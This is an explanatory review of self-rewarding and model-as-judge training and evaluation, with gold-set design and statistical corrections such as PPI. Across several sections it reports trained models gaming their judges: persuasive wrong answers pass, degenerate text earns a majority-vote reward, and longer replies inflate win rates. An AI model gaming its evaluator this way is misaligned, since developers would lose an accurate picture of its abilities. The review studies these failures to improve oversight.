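Zhou's headline result comes from a setting that leaves much room for error. The model had its reasoning mode turned off and returned only a final number with brief working. Qwen3-4B got 21 percent right in this format but solved 93 percent when it worked as an independent judge. When the Qwen models could reason step by step, they were right 76 to 88 percent of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

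The large gap didn't necessarily return on harder questions. On difficult competition problems, with reasoning allowed, Qwen3-4B was right 64 percent of the time and had a gap of 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, accuracy was 89 percent and the judge slightly understated it. The effect was weaker in a Llama model that judged itself, probably because it accepted only 13 percent of its wrong answers to begin with.

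The programming problems are the best evidence against the objection that the setting was artificial. Even when the 1.7-billion-parameter model could reason at length, it solved only 30 percent of them and accepted 45 percent of its wrong programs, for a gap of about 28 points before any training or selection. Strong models also make frequent mistakes when the task is hard enough, but these programs came from a very small model, so they don't establish how often a strong model would accept its own mistakes.

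The effect also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. A developer who saw only one of those two runs could wrongly conclude that the method was safe.

Many of the secondary results in Zhou's single-author preprint rest on 128 audit questions. At that sample size, an accuracy of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the audit could miss a modest real gain. Wang saw the same pattern with separate judges and a different training algorithm, which makes a coding error or an effect specific to DPO a less likely explanation. Both studies used small models on the same collection of grade-school problems.

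### Self-judging that worked

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports real gains from a similar loop, also known as RLSR. A frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged the answers of the copy being trained. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program checked whether the answers were correct, but its verdicts did not affect the reward. With the best of four judging prompts, the model improved by about 20 percent over its starting performance, the same gain as when the program's verdicts were the reward instead.

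The other three prompts failed because the model found ways to make the judge accept wrong answers, and the score it gave itself diverged from its true score. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompt to reduce false acceptances, which they measured with the program. Training with the successful prompt didn't use an answer key, but the researchers needed one to know which of the four prompts to trust.

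They also tested the method on integrals. On a simple set, the judge wrongly accepted about 10 percent of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10 percent of right ones. The starting accuracy was 54 percent once formatting errors were set aside, so the formula gives

$$\text{gap} = 0.46 \times 0.10 - 0.54 \times 0.10 \approx -0.01$$

The judge's pass rate was almost exactly right, and about 91 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 28 percent in Zhou's experiment. Accuracy rose even though the false-positive rate also increased slightly.

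Much of the difference from Zhou's results probably comes from how easily the judge could check an answer. Checking whether a Countdown expression hits its target takes a little arithmetic, and a candidate integral can be checked by differentiating it. Checking the answer to a grade-school word problem, however, largely means solving the problem again. Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the final answer, so the model's explanation couldn't influence the verdict. Freezing the judge can't be the main reason for the success, because Wang's judges were also frozen and were still fooled during training.

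In the most autonomous version, the model wrote its own practice integrals and then took the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Its score rose by 8 points to 43 percent, one point above GPT-4o. The exam has 20 problems, so that lead is a fifth of a problem. In a different experiment, with GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger reasoning model improved from 50 to 67 percent, although GPT-4o scored 42. A judge can evidently be used to train a model that solves problems better than the judge does, provided that checking is easier than solving.

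### Gains followed by collapse

A model can also supervise itself without a judge that reads the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. A solution y earned the reward

$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if its final answer matches the majority's}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

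Majority voting can produce the right label even when most solutions are wrong. If 12 of 32 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 are spread over ten different wrong ones, the right number is still the most common answer and becomes the label. A solution with an isolated wrong answer gets no reward, however persuasive it is.

On two of three training sets, the method matched training with the true answers. At its peak, it roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on three competition tests that weren't used in training. On the hardest training set (DAPO), accuracy reached about 75 percent of the level achieved with the true answers, then began to decline after about 400 to 600 steps. As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Every solution then agreed with the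 majority, which earned a perfect reward and made the gap between reward and accuracy nearly as large as possible.

The collapse looks different from the one in Zhou's experiment because the rewards differ. When a judge reads the solutions and rewards plausibility, the model writes neat working with a wrong total. A majority vote rewards only agreement between final answers, so the working can turn into nonsense.

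Shafayat and colleagues found that majority labels from the frozen starting model gave similar gains with far more stable training, which suggests that updating the labeler every round added little and contributed to the collapse. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when they chose that third by how strongly the model's answers agreed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every reward it tested that a model derives from its own answers eventually led to collapse, regardless of the settings. Newer methods try to intervene before a wrong majority becomes established, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that their reward still depends on the model's own answers.

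### What a gain in accuracy can mean

Higher accuracy against an answer key may not mean that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes miss a question it usually gets right. Training can raise its average accuracy by making it give its most likely answer more consistently, without changing which answer is most likely, an effect researchers call sharpening.

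Wang separated the two effects by grading randomly sampled answers and the answers each model gives when it always picks its most probable next word. After 50 steps of training against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of sampled answers had risen by 13 points for one model and 23 for the other. The accuracy of the most-probable-word answers changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither clearly different from zero. Early training with the answer key produced the same pattern, so sharpening isn't a sign that a model has fooled its judge.

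*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* concludes that rewards of this kind work by sharpening, which helps while the model's confidence matches its correctness. One of Shafayat and colleagues' results fits this. They measured their large gains by averaging over 32 sampled solutions. When they instead trained on the test questions and compared majority votes from before and after, the gains were fairly small. A majority vote from the untrained model therefore captures much of the gain that sharpening can offer, which makes it a useful baseline.

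Shafayat and colleagues also kept the peak performance on DAPO by using true answers to about 170 problems, 1 percent of the dataset, to detect the collapse and stop training early. Because they used this labeled set to choose when to stop, it can't also serve as the gold set.

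## Can a second model serve as the independent evaluator on open-ended tasks?

Nobody can write an answer key for consoling letters or business advice, so developers usually have a second model grade them. Without a key, it's hard to tell whether that model shares the training judge's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of AI systems that their creators describe as recursively self-improving. Of these, 25 included open-ended tasks. Human raters alone did the final grading in one, a model judge alone in four, and a mixture of graders in 15. The other five reported no grading beyond the tasks used in development. An AI assistant proposed most of these classifications and people checked only some, so the counts are approximate.

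### The first self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues used their model's own grades to choose its training data, but they measured the result by other means. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0 and graded its answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations. They used answer keys to score its answers to school math (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The last row of the table shows how often the model, acting as a judge, ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

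| Measure | Source of the verdict | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K accuracy | answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | answer key | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy as a judge | human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

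The researchers also rated answers themselves, comparing each version with a baseline model on 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. Later versions beat the baseline by wider margins, which matched GPT-4's judgments. This is the best evidence that the improvement was real, although the sample was small and people can share GPT-4's preferences.

The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, doubled while its accuracy on both answer-key tests fell. Yuan and colleagues had expected little or no improvement on these tests because their training prompts had little to do with them, so the lower scores don't mean that the model's writing got worse. But its answers also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and the researchers acknowledged that this may have influenced the comparisons.

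The rise in judging accuracy is also only partly reassuring. The test used answers written by people, so it didn't measure how accurately the model judged its own increasingly long answers. Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from earlier training on 1,630 example judgments, selected by the researchers because they agreed with human rankings. That training raised its accuracy from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, and the two self-rewarding rounds added only three points.

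Self-rewarding trains a model to write better answers but doesn't directly train it to judge them. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by having the model also compare pairs of its own judgments and learn from the ones it rated better. The same model thus wrote the answers, judged them and judged the judgments. To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers favored shorter answers among those with similar scores.

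The length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, again with a GPT-4 model as the grader. Chen and colleagues note that the researchers had compared settings for their length control on the same benchmark, so the test items had already influenced a design choice.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's length correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, if p is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer,

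$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta L) + d$$

Here θ is the tested model's general advantage over its opponent, ΔL is the standardized difference in length between the two answers, and d adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. φ measures how much length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, an answer ten times as long gets little more credit than one three times as long. The length-controlled win rate is the average p with the length term set to zero.

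Suppose the shop's new model writes longer replies than the old one and wins 62 percent of comparisons. Its log-odds of winning are log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If the length term accounts for 0.40 of this, the remaining 0.09 corresponds to a win rate of only 52 percent.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the self-rewarding loop with a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three rounds of 4,000 prompts each. A GPT-4 model graded the results on AlpacaEval.

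| Version | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The raw win rate rose 12 points, but the length-controlled rate ended only half a point above where it started. The controlled rate rose three points in the first round, which may reflect a small real improvement, then fell while the answers kept getting longer. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 25 percent has a margin of error of about three points, so chance could explain the changes in the controlled rate but not the rise in the raw rate.

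The model could learn little else from the training judge. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the Mistral-7B-Instruct judge was right only about 60 percent of the time. A version built from the base Mistral-7B was right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, and its length-controlled win rate barely changed over three rounds either.

GPT-4 came from a different developer and had no part in choosing the training answers, but it still gave higher win rates to a model that had mainly learned to write longer answers. An unrelated judge can therefore share a bias with the training judge, in which case the coupling λ is above zero.

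Controlling for length can remove credit that a longer reply deserves for answering a question the shorter one missed. It also leaves every other shared bias in place. Zhou and colleagues developed a training method that penalized length and used only pairs on which two of the model's own ways of ranking answers agreed. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.1 to 35.0 percent, but GPT-4 was still the grader, and accuracy on school math and general knowledge didn't improve. The method may well produce better answers, but controlling for length can't rule out that it also taught the model a tone or format that GPT-4 overrates.

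### An evolved prover and its own grader

In two 2026 projects, the apparent gain depended heavily on the grader. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites the instructions and code around a language model without retraining the model. The system improves two agents together, one that writes mathematical proofs and one that grades them. The grader stays fixed for a period, and a new one replaces it only if it scores higher on proofs that people have graded.

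Three graders, including the system's own, scored the finished prover's work from 0 to 7. Iacob and colleagues report the averages with and without the system's grader, so readers can calculate the scores it gave.

| Prover | All three graders | Without the system's own grader | The system's own grader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved with its grader | 4.33 | 4.03 | about 4.93 |
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 | about 4.05 |
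| Evolved with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | about 3.99 |

The system's own grader scored the system's prover almost 0.9 points higher than the human-designed prover, which accounts for its entire lead over that prover on the full panel. With the system's grader removed from the panel, the system's prover still leads the one evolved with a fixed grader, but by 0.43 points instead of 0.60.

None of these differences is reliable, because the reported standard errors are about 0.4 points. The standard errors for the pass rates imply about 60 grades per prover, or 20 proofs if each grader scored every proof. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, 55.0 percent of the time compared with 48.3 percent, even though the panel included the system's own grader.

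The related grader could still be right. It was the most accurate grader that Iacob and colleagues compared on a benchmark of human-graded proofs, but the evolved prover didn't write those proofs. A grader can be accurate on existing work and still overrate the style of a prover that its own verdicts helped select. Expert grades on the evolved prover's proofs would show whether the related grader overrates them.

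The same project also evolved an agent that writes scientific papers. Four model reviewers, including the system's own, accepted an average of 40.5 percent of its papers, compared with 21.8 percent for a writer evolved with a fixed reviewer. Excluding the system's own reviewer changes the averages to 43.7 and 25.7 percent, so here the lead remains, shrinking only from 18.7 to 18.0 points.

No human reviewer read the papers. The four reviewers accepted 5, 31, 40 and 86 percent of the evolved writer's papers, so it is unclear what standard an average acceptance rate represents. Iacob and colleagues ran most of the project on GPT-5.5, so these reviewers apparently differ in their instructions and code but not in the underlying model. Dropping one reviewer can't remove a bias that comes from GPT-5.5.

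### Judged gains and executable tests

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu et al., 2026) had one model, Qwen3.6-27B, solve research tasks, judge the results and improve its own working method. The method, called MASS, divides each task among several copies of the model. The model tries different ways of organizing the copies, keeps those it judges best and trains on the resulting work. The researchers ran two such cycles with eight training tasks.

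GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training decisions, compared the trained model's work with the starting model's on three new research tasks. They preferred the trained model in 53.9 percent of verdicts after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. The win rates on the three tasks after one cycle were 48, 45 and 68 percent, so the trained model came out ahead overall only because of the third task. GPT-5.5 had also written the tasks, so it wasn't fully independent.

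On public benchmarks, the grader was either a pair of models or a program.

| Benchmark | Source of the verdict | Starting model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench, research papers (0–10) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| ScienceAgentBench, scientific programs | executed programs | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench, data modeling (normalized) | hidden test data | 0.473 | 0.482 |
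| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | test suites | 62.6% | 61.1% |

Two of the four programmatic scores rose slightly and two fell slightly, and none of these changes is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The larger gains therefore depend on model judges. The programmatic scores don't refute the gains on research tasks, because repairing software and writing a research report require different skills.

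The MLR-Bench score rose because the trained model delivered more papers, which can be counted without a judge. A missing paper scored zero, and the trained model delivered 50 papers in 60 attempts, compared with 31 for the starting model. The average score of delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, though this doesn't prove that quality dropped, because the extra papers may have been on harder topics. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on another research benchmark, where the number of reports produced in 120 attempts rose from 60 to 91 while the average score per report fell. Finishing more often is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model writes better papers.

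The model's agreement with the two outside judges on the research tasks also rose after training, from 73 to 93 percent. Lee and colleagues interpret this as better evaluation, and it may be. Without human labels, though, we can't tell whether the model became a more accurate judge or moved closer to the preferences of GPT-5.5 and Claude.

### What makes a second judge independent?

Simple agreement is a poor measure of whether two judges make the same mistakes, because two accurate models will agree on most questions however different they are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for accuracy. Their measure, called CAPA, uses the probabilities that two models give to the options in multiple-choice questions:

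$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement that two models with these accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose both models give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. They would both be right with probability 0.64 and both be wrong with probability 0.04. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If observed agreement is 0.74, κ_p is about 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy.

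Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by this measure, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable. A developer who replaces a weak outside judge with a stronger one may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. It therefore makes sense to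 pick a judge from another family, but doing so doesn't ensure that its errors are independent of those of the model it evaluates.

Both results come from questions with fixed options. Two judges could make quite different mistakes on a knowledge test and still both favor long, polite replies. Chen and colleagues add that the same model can share more or less of another judge's bias depending on its instructions and the task. A similarity score can help a developer choose among candidate judges, but it can't show that a judge is suitable for grading emails.

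### Panels and explicit rubrics

A panel averages away only the mistakes that its members don't share. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

$$s^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Averaging five judges' scores reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to three fifths if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, even fifty judges can't bring it below half. On math problems, the model being trained eventually fooled even C. Zhou's unanimous panel of judges from three model families.

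A more detailed rubric doesn't solve the problem either. A rubric breaks a grade into separate requirements, such as whether a reply states the return deadline, which should leave less room for taste. In Pombal and colleagues' test, where a program also checked the requirements, some judges were still up to 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer if they had written it.

Judges showed self-preference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that require judgment. The bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced it but didn't remove it. A rubric is still useful because it turns a vague disagreement about quality into specific claims that a person can check.

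### Testing a candidate evaluator

The most direct test of an evaluator is to compare its judgments with trusted labels on outputs from both before and after training. Both are needed because an evaluator that agreed with people on ordinary replies may not have encountered many of the polished but wrong replies that the new model writes.

The judge's errors may have changed direction even if its agreement rate hasn't changed, so checking the rate alone isn't enough. Suppose the shop's experts label 200 replies from the old model and 200 from the new one, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

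| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the experts accept | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong replies the judge accepts | 15 | 27 |
| Right replies the judge rejects | 15 | 3 |
| Replies the judge accepts | 160 | 184 |
| Agreement between judge and experts | 85% | 85% |

The judge reports that the acceptance rate rose from 80 to 92 percent, while the experts see no change. Agreement stays at 85 percent because the judge makes 30 mistakes on each set. Before training, the mistakes canceled out. Afterwards, nearly all of them favor the model. The useful figure is the judge's gain minus the experts' gain on the same replies:

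$$\text{excess gain} = (92 - 80) - (80 - 80) = 12 \text{ points}$$

With these sample sizes, the excess has a margin of error of about 7 points. The judge clearly fails, since its errors could account for the entire reported gain. If the excess had been close to zero, the shop could reasonably use the judge on thousands of other replies from the same two models. The shop would need new labels after another round of training, because the new model might behave differently.

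If the evaluator is a panel, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the score with and without the system's own judge, as Iacob and colleagues did for their prover. The same comparison makes sense for any judge otherwise connected to the project, such as one that runs on the same underlying model as the trained model, chose or wrote the training data, helped select the final version, or wrote the test tasks. For example, Lee and colleagues' results would be easier to interpret if they reported Claude's and GPT-5.5's verdicts separately.

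If removing a related judge from the panel eliminates the gain, the result depends on that judge. The judge could still be correct, and expert labels on a sample of the disputed outputs can show whether it is. If the gain remains, the other judges may all share a bias, so they also need to be checked against expert labels.

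## How is a held-out human gold set built and used?

Developers use "gold set" to mean three different things, and labels that suit one purpose may be useless for another. Expert labels can test a model or a judge, depending on whose answers the experts labeled.

An answer key lists the correct results for a fixed set of questions. Every newly trained model answers the same questions, and a program compares its answers with the key, so checking another model takes almost no extra work. For the audit in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, C. Zhou used a key for the math problems and hidden software tests for the programming problems.

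Fresh human judgments are people's ratings of the newest model's answers. They work for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, but each rating applies to only one answer, so people have to rate new answers after every round of training.

A calibration set consists of answers that people have already labeled, and the developer uses it to count a judge's mistakes. Suppose the shop has 400 labeled replies from last year's model, and its judge agrees with the experts on 95 percent of them. Because the new model wrote none of those replies, the shop can't learn from this result how good the new model is or whether the judge will miss its mistakes.

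| Gold set | What carries the labels | What it measures | Human work after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | fixed questions | the newest model's accuracy | none |
| Fresh judgments | the newest model's answers | the newest model's quality | a new set of ratings |
| Calibration set | answers written earlier | the judge's errors on those answers | none, but the labels go stale |

If the judge also scores the answers that people have just rated, the same labels measure both the model and the judge.

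Who supplied the labels also matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39. The judge's 51.9 percent agreement on the full set is therefore mostly agreement with another model, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness.

### Choosing, sealing and rating the items

The items should be a random sample of the work the model will do. The shop could draw 500 emails at random from a recent month, for example, instead of inventing test emails or picking interesting ones. If refund requests are rare but expensive to get wrong, it can include extra ones and weight the results by each type's share of its email. Suppose refund requests make up 10 percent of the shop's email but half of the gold set, and the model gets 60 percent of them right and 90 percent of the others. Its accuracy on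 the shop's email is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 90, or 87 percent, although it got only 75 percent of the gold set right.

Before the first round of training, the shop should seal the set by finalizing the emails and grading instructions and removing those emails and any near copies from the training data. Zhou ran an automated check that no prompt for a code judge contained the test results. He also recorded a hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. He used the most recent programming problems available, which the models were less likely to have seen in their original training.

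The sealed plan should also include rules for awkward cases. Zhou's programming audit gives two values, 20 and 28 points, for the gap between the small judge's acceptance rate and the real pass rate before any selection. Most of the difference comes from whether the calculation includes programs for which the judge gave no readable verdict. Either choice is defensible, but a developer who chooses after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

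Raters shouldn't know which model or round produced a reply, because they may expect the latest version to be better. Removing the labels and mixing old and new replies in random order helps hide this. Mixing also protects the comparison if raters become stricter or more tired over the weeks, since the change affects both models' replies. The new model's style may still reveal it, and if raters can guess which model wrote a reply much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

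At least two people should independently rate some of the same replies so that the shop can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it may occur by chance. If two experts each accept 80 percent of replies, they would agree on 68 percent even if their verdicts were unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for chance agreement with a formula of the same form as CAPA's. If the experts agree on 84 percent of replies, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

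Random rating mistakes make a real gain look smaller. If raters get 10 percent of verdicts wrong in each direction, a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 percent looks like a rise from 74 to 78 percent. A third expert can settle disagreements under a rule written in advance. This is better than dropping the disputed replies, which may contain the subtle errors the gold set is supposed to catch.

### How many comparisons are enough?

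For n independent comparisons and a true win rate of p, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near a 50 percent win rate, 400 comparisons give a standard error of 2.5 points. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 4.9 points. Turning the formula around gives the number of comparisons needed for a margin of m:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

A margin of 3 points takes about 1,070 comparisons. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the shop instead measures accuracy and expects about 90 percent, a 3-point margin takes about 385 replies.

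Even 1,070 comparisons may be too few to detect a 3-point improvement. If the new model's true win rate is 53 percent, a sample of that size has only an even chance of ruling out 50 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 2,200 comparisons.

Collecting three votes on each of 400 pairs, instead of one, reduces the effect of rating mistakes. The result still depends on the same 400 emails, so the votes don't amount to 1,200 comparisons.

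Reusing the set to choose among versions of a model adds another kind of error by inflating the winner's score. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions on 400 comparisons each and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' random errors are unrelated, that score will be about 4.7 points too high on average. The real excess is usually smaller because versions of one model tend to get the same items wrong. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing among versions with a separate development set and opening the sealed set only for the chosen version.

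### Correcting a pass rate with the judge's error rates

Experts can't read 100,000 replies, but they can label enough of them to estimate how often the judge is wrong. The formula that gives the pass rate from the model's accuracy A and the judge's error rates also works in reverse. With FPR for the judge's false-positive rate and TPR for its true-positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts), solving for A gives

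$$A = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. In the paper's main example, the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent, the pass rate rises only from 60 to 66 percent. The pass rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below 75 percent and understates it above that.

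The correction fails badly if the error rates are out of date. In one of Zhou's runs, the model judging its own math answers had an FPR of 0.651 and a TPR of 0.964 before training. Afterwards they were 0.906 and 0.965. With those later rates and an accuracy of about 20 percent, the pass rate works out to about 0.918. A developer who still used the error rates from before training would calculate

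$$A = \frac{0.918 - 0.651}{0.964 - 0.651} \approx 0.85$$

and report 85 percent accuracy for a model that gets four problems in five wrong. The new rates give

$$A = \frac{0.918 - 0.906}{0.965 - 0.906} \approx 0.20$$

This matches the true accuracy only because the pass rate was calculated from it. In practice, the estimate would be very unstable because the denominator is only 0.059. If the developer's estimate of the FPR were one point too low, the estimated accuracy would be 32 percent, and if it were one point too high, 4 percent. Reducing the FPR's standard error to one point would take about 850 labeled wrong answers. A random sample of 850 labeled answers would measure the accuracy directly, without a judge, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

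Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled answers and on the answers being evaluated. Their correction then works even if one set contains many more correct answers than the other. Training against a judge can break this assumption, as it did in Zhou's run.

The assumption can also fail when neither model was trained against the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with an answer key, so the true difference was known. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

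| Estimate | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a 4.8-point lead for Gemma into a 33-point deficit, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers (TPR − FPR of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09). Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Shared rates also put the wrong model ahead with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. In math, the shared correction made the comparison worse even though the judge's error rates for the two models weren't clearly different.

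The same problem arises when a developer corrects the scores from before and after training with one set of error rates.

Even with current error rates, correcting the judge may be a poor use of human labels. Suppose the evaluated model's true accuracy is 50 percent, and 200 human labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, are used to correct Lee and Zeng's example judge. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If experts instead label 200 random answers and count the right ones, the margin is about 7 points.

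If a judge recognizes right and wrong answers equally well, the correction can beat direct counting only when the judge identifies more than about 85 percent of each correctly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

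Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine a few human labels with many model predictions that doesn't depend on separate error rates. The method, PPI, starts with the judge's average and adds a correction that people measure on a small sample. Let g be the judge's verdict on an answer and h the human verdict, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. With N unlabeled answers and n labeled ones, the estimate is

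$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - g_j)$$

Suppose the shop's judge accepts 92 percent of 10,000 new replies. Experts label a further 400 replies from the same model, chosen at random, and accept 79 percent. The judge accepts 91 percent of those 400, so its acceptance rate is 12 points too high. The estimated accuracy is 92 − 12, or 80 percent. This is one point above the experts' figure because the judge accepted a slightly smaller share of the 400 replies than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were slightly worse.

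The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever caused it. A developer can therefore use a related judge, or even the training judge, and still get an unbiased estimate. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested an extreme case in which five image-recognition models rated their confidence in their own answers. Correcting these ratings with a small set of human labels gave estimates as precise as those from about 50 percent more labels without PPI.

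PPI requires the labeled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test, so old labels can't be reused for a new model. The judge must also not have learned from those labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the judge's predictions otherwise look too accurate on the labeled sample, which makes the margins of error too narrow. PPI also can't correct bias in the human labels, so if the experts overrate apologies, the estimate will have the same bias.

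With a poor judge, plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight w that reduces the judge's influence:

$$\hat{A} = \bar{h} + w\,(\bar{g}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \bar{g}_{\text{labeled}})$$

The bars stand for averages. With w = 1, this is plain PPI, and with w = 0, the estimate is just the experts' average. Suppose that on the shop's 400 labeled replies, the judge accepts 56 that the experts reject and rejects 8 that they accept. The best weight is then about 0.6, which gives an accuracy of 79.6 percent with a margin of 3.6 points, compared with 4.0 points from the experts' labels alone. Although the judge agrees with the experts on 84 percent of replies, its 10,000 verdicts narrow the margin only as much as about 90 extra human labels would.

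### The limit on saving labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, showed that savings this small are normal. They considered every unbiased method that combines a random sample of trusted labels with any number of yes-or-no verdicts from a judge. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the labels can be worth at most

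$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their actual number. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, even an unlimited supply of verdicts can't do more than double the value of the labels.

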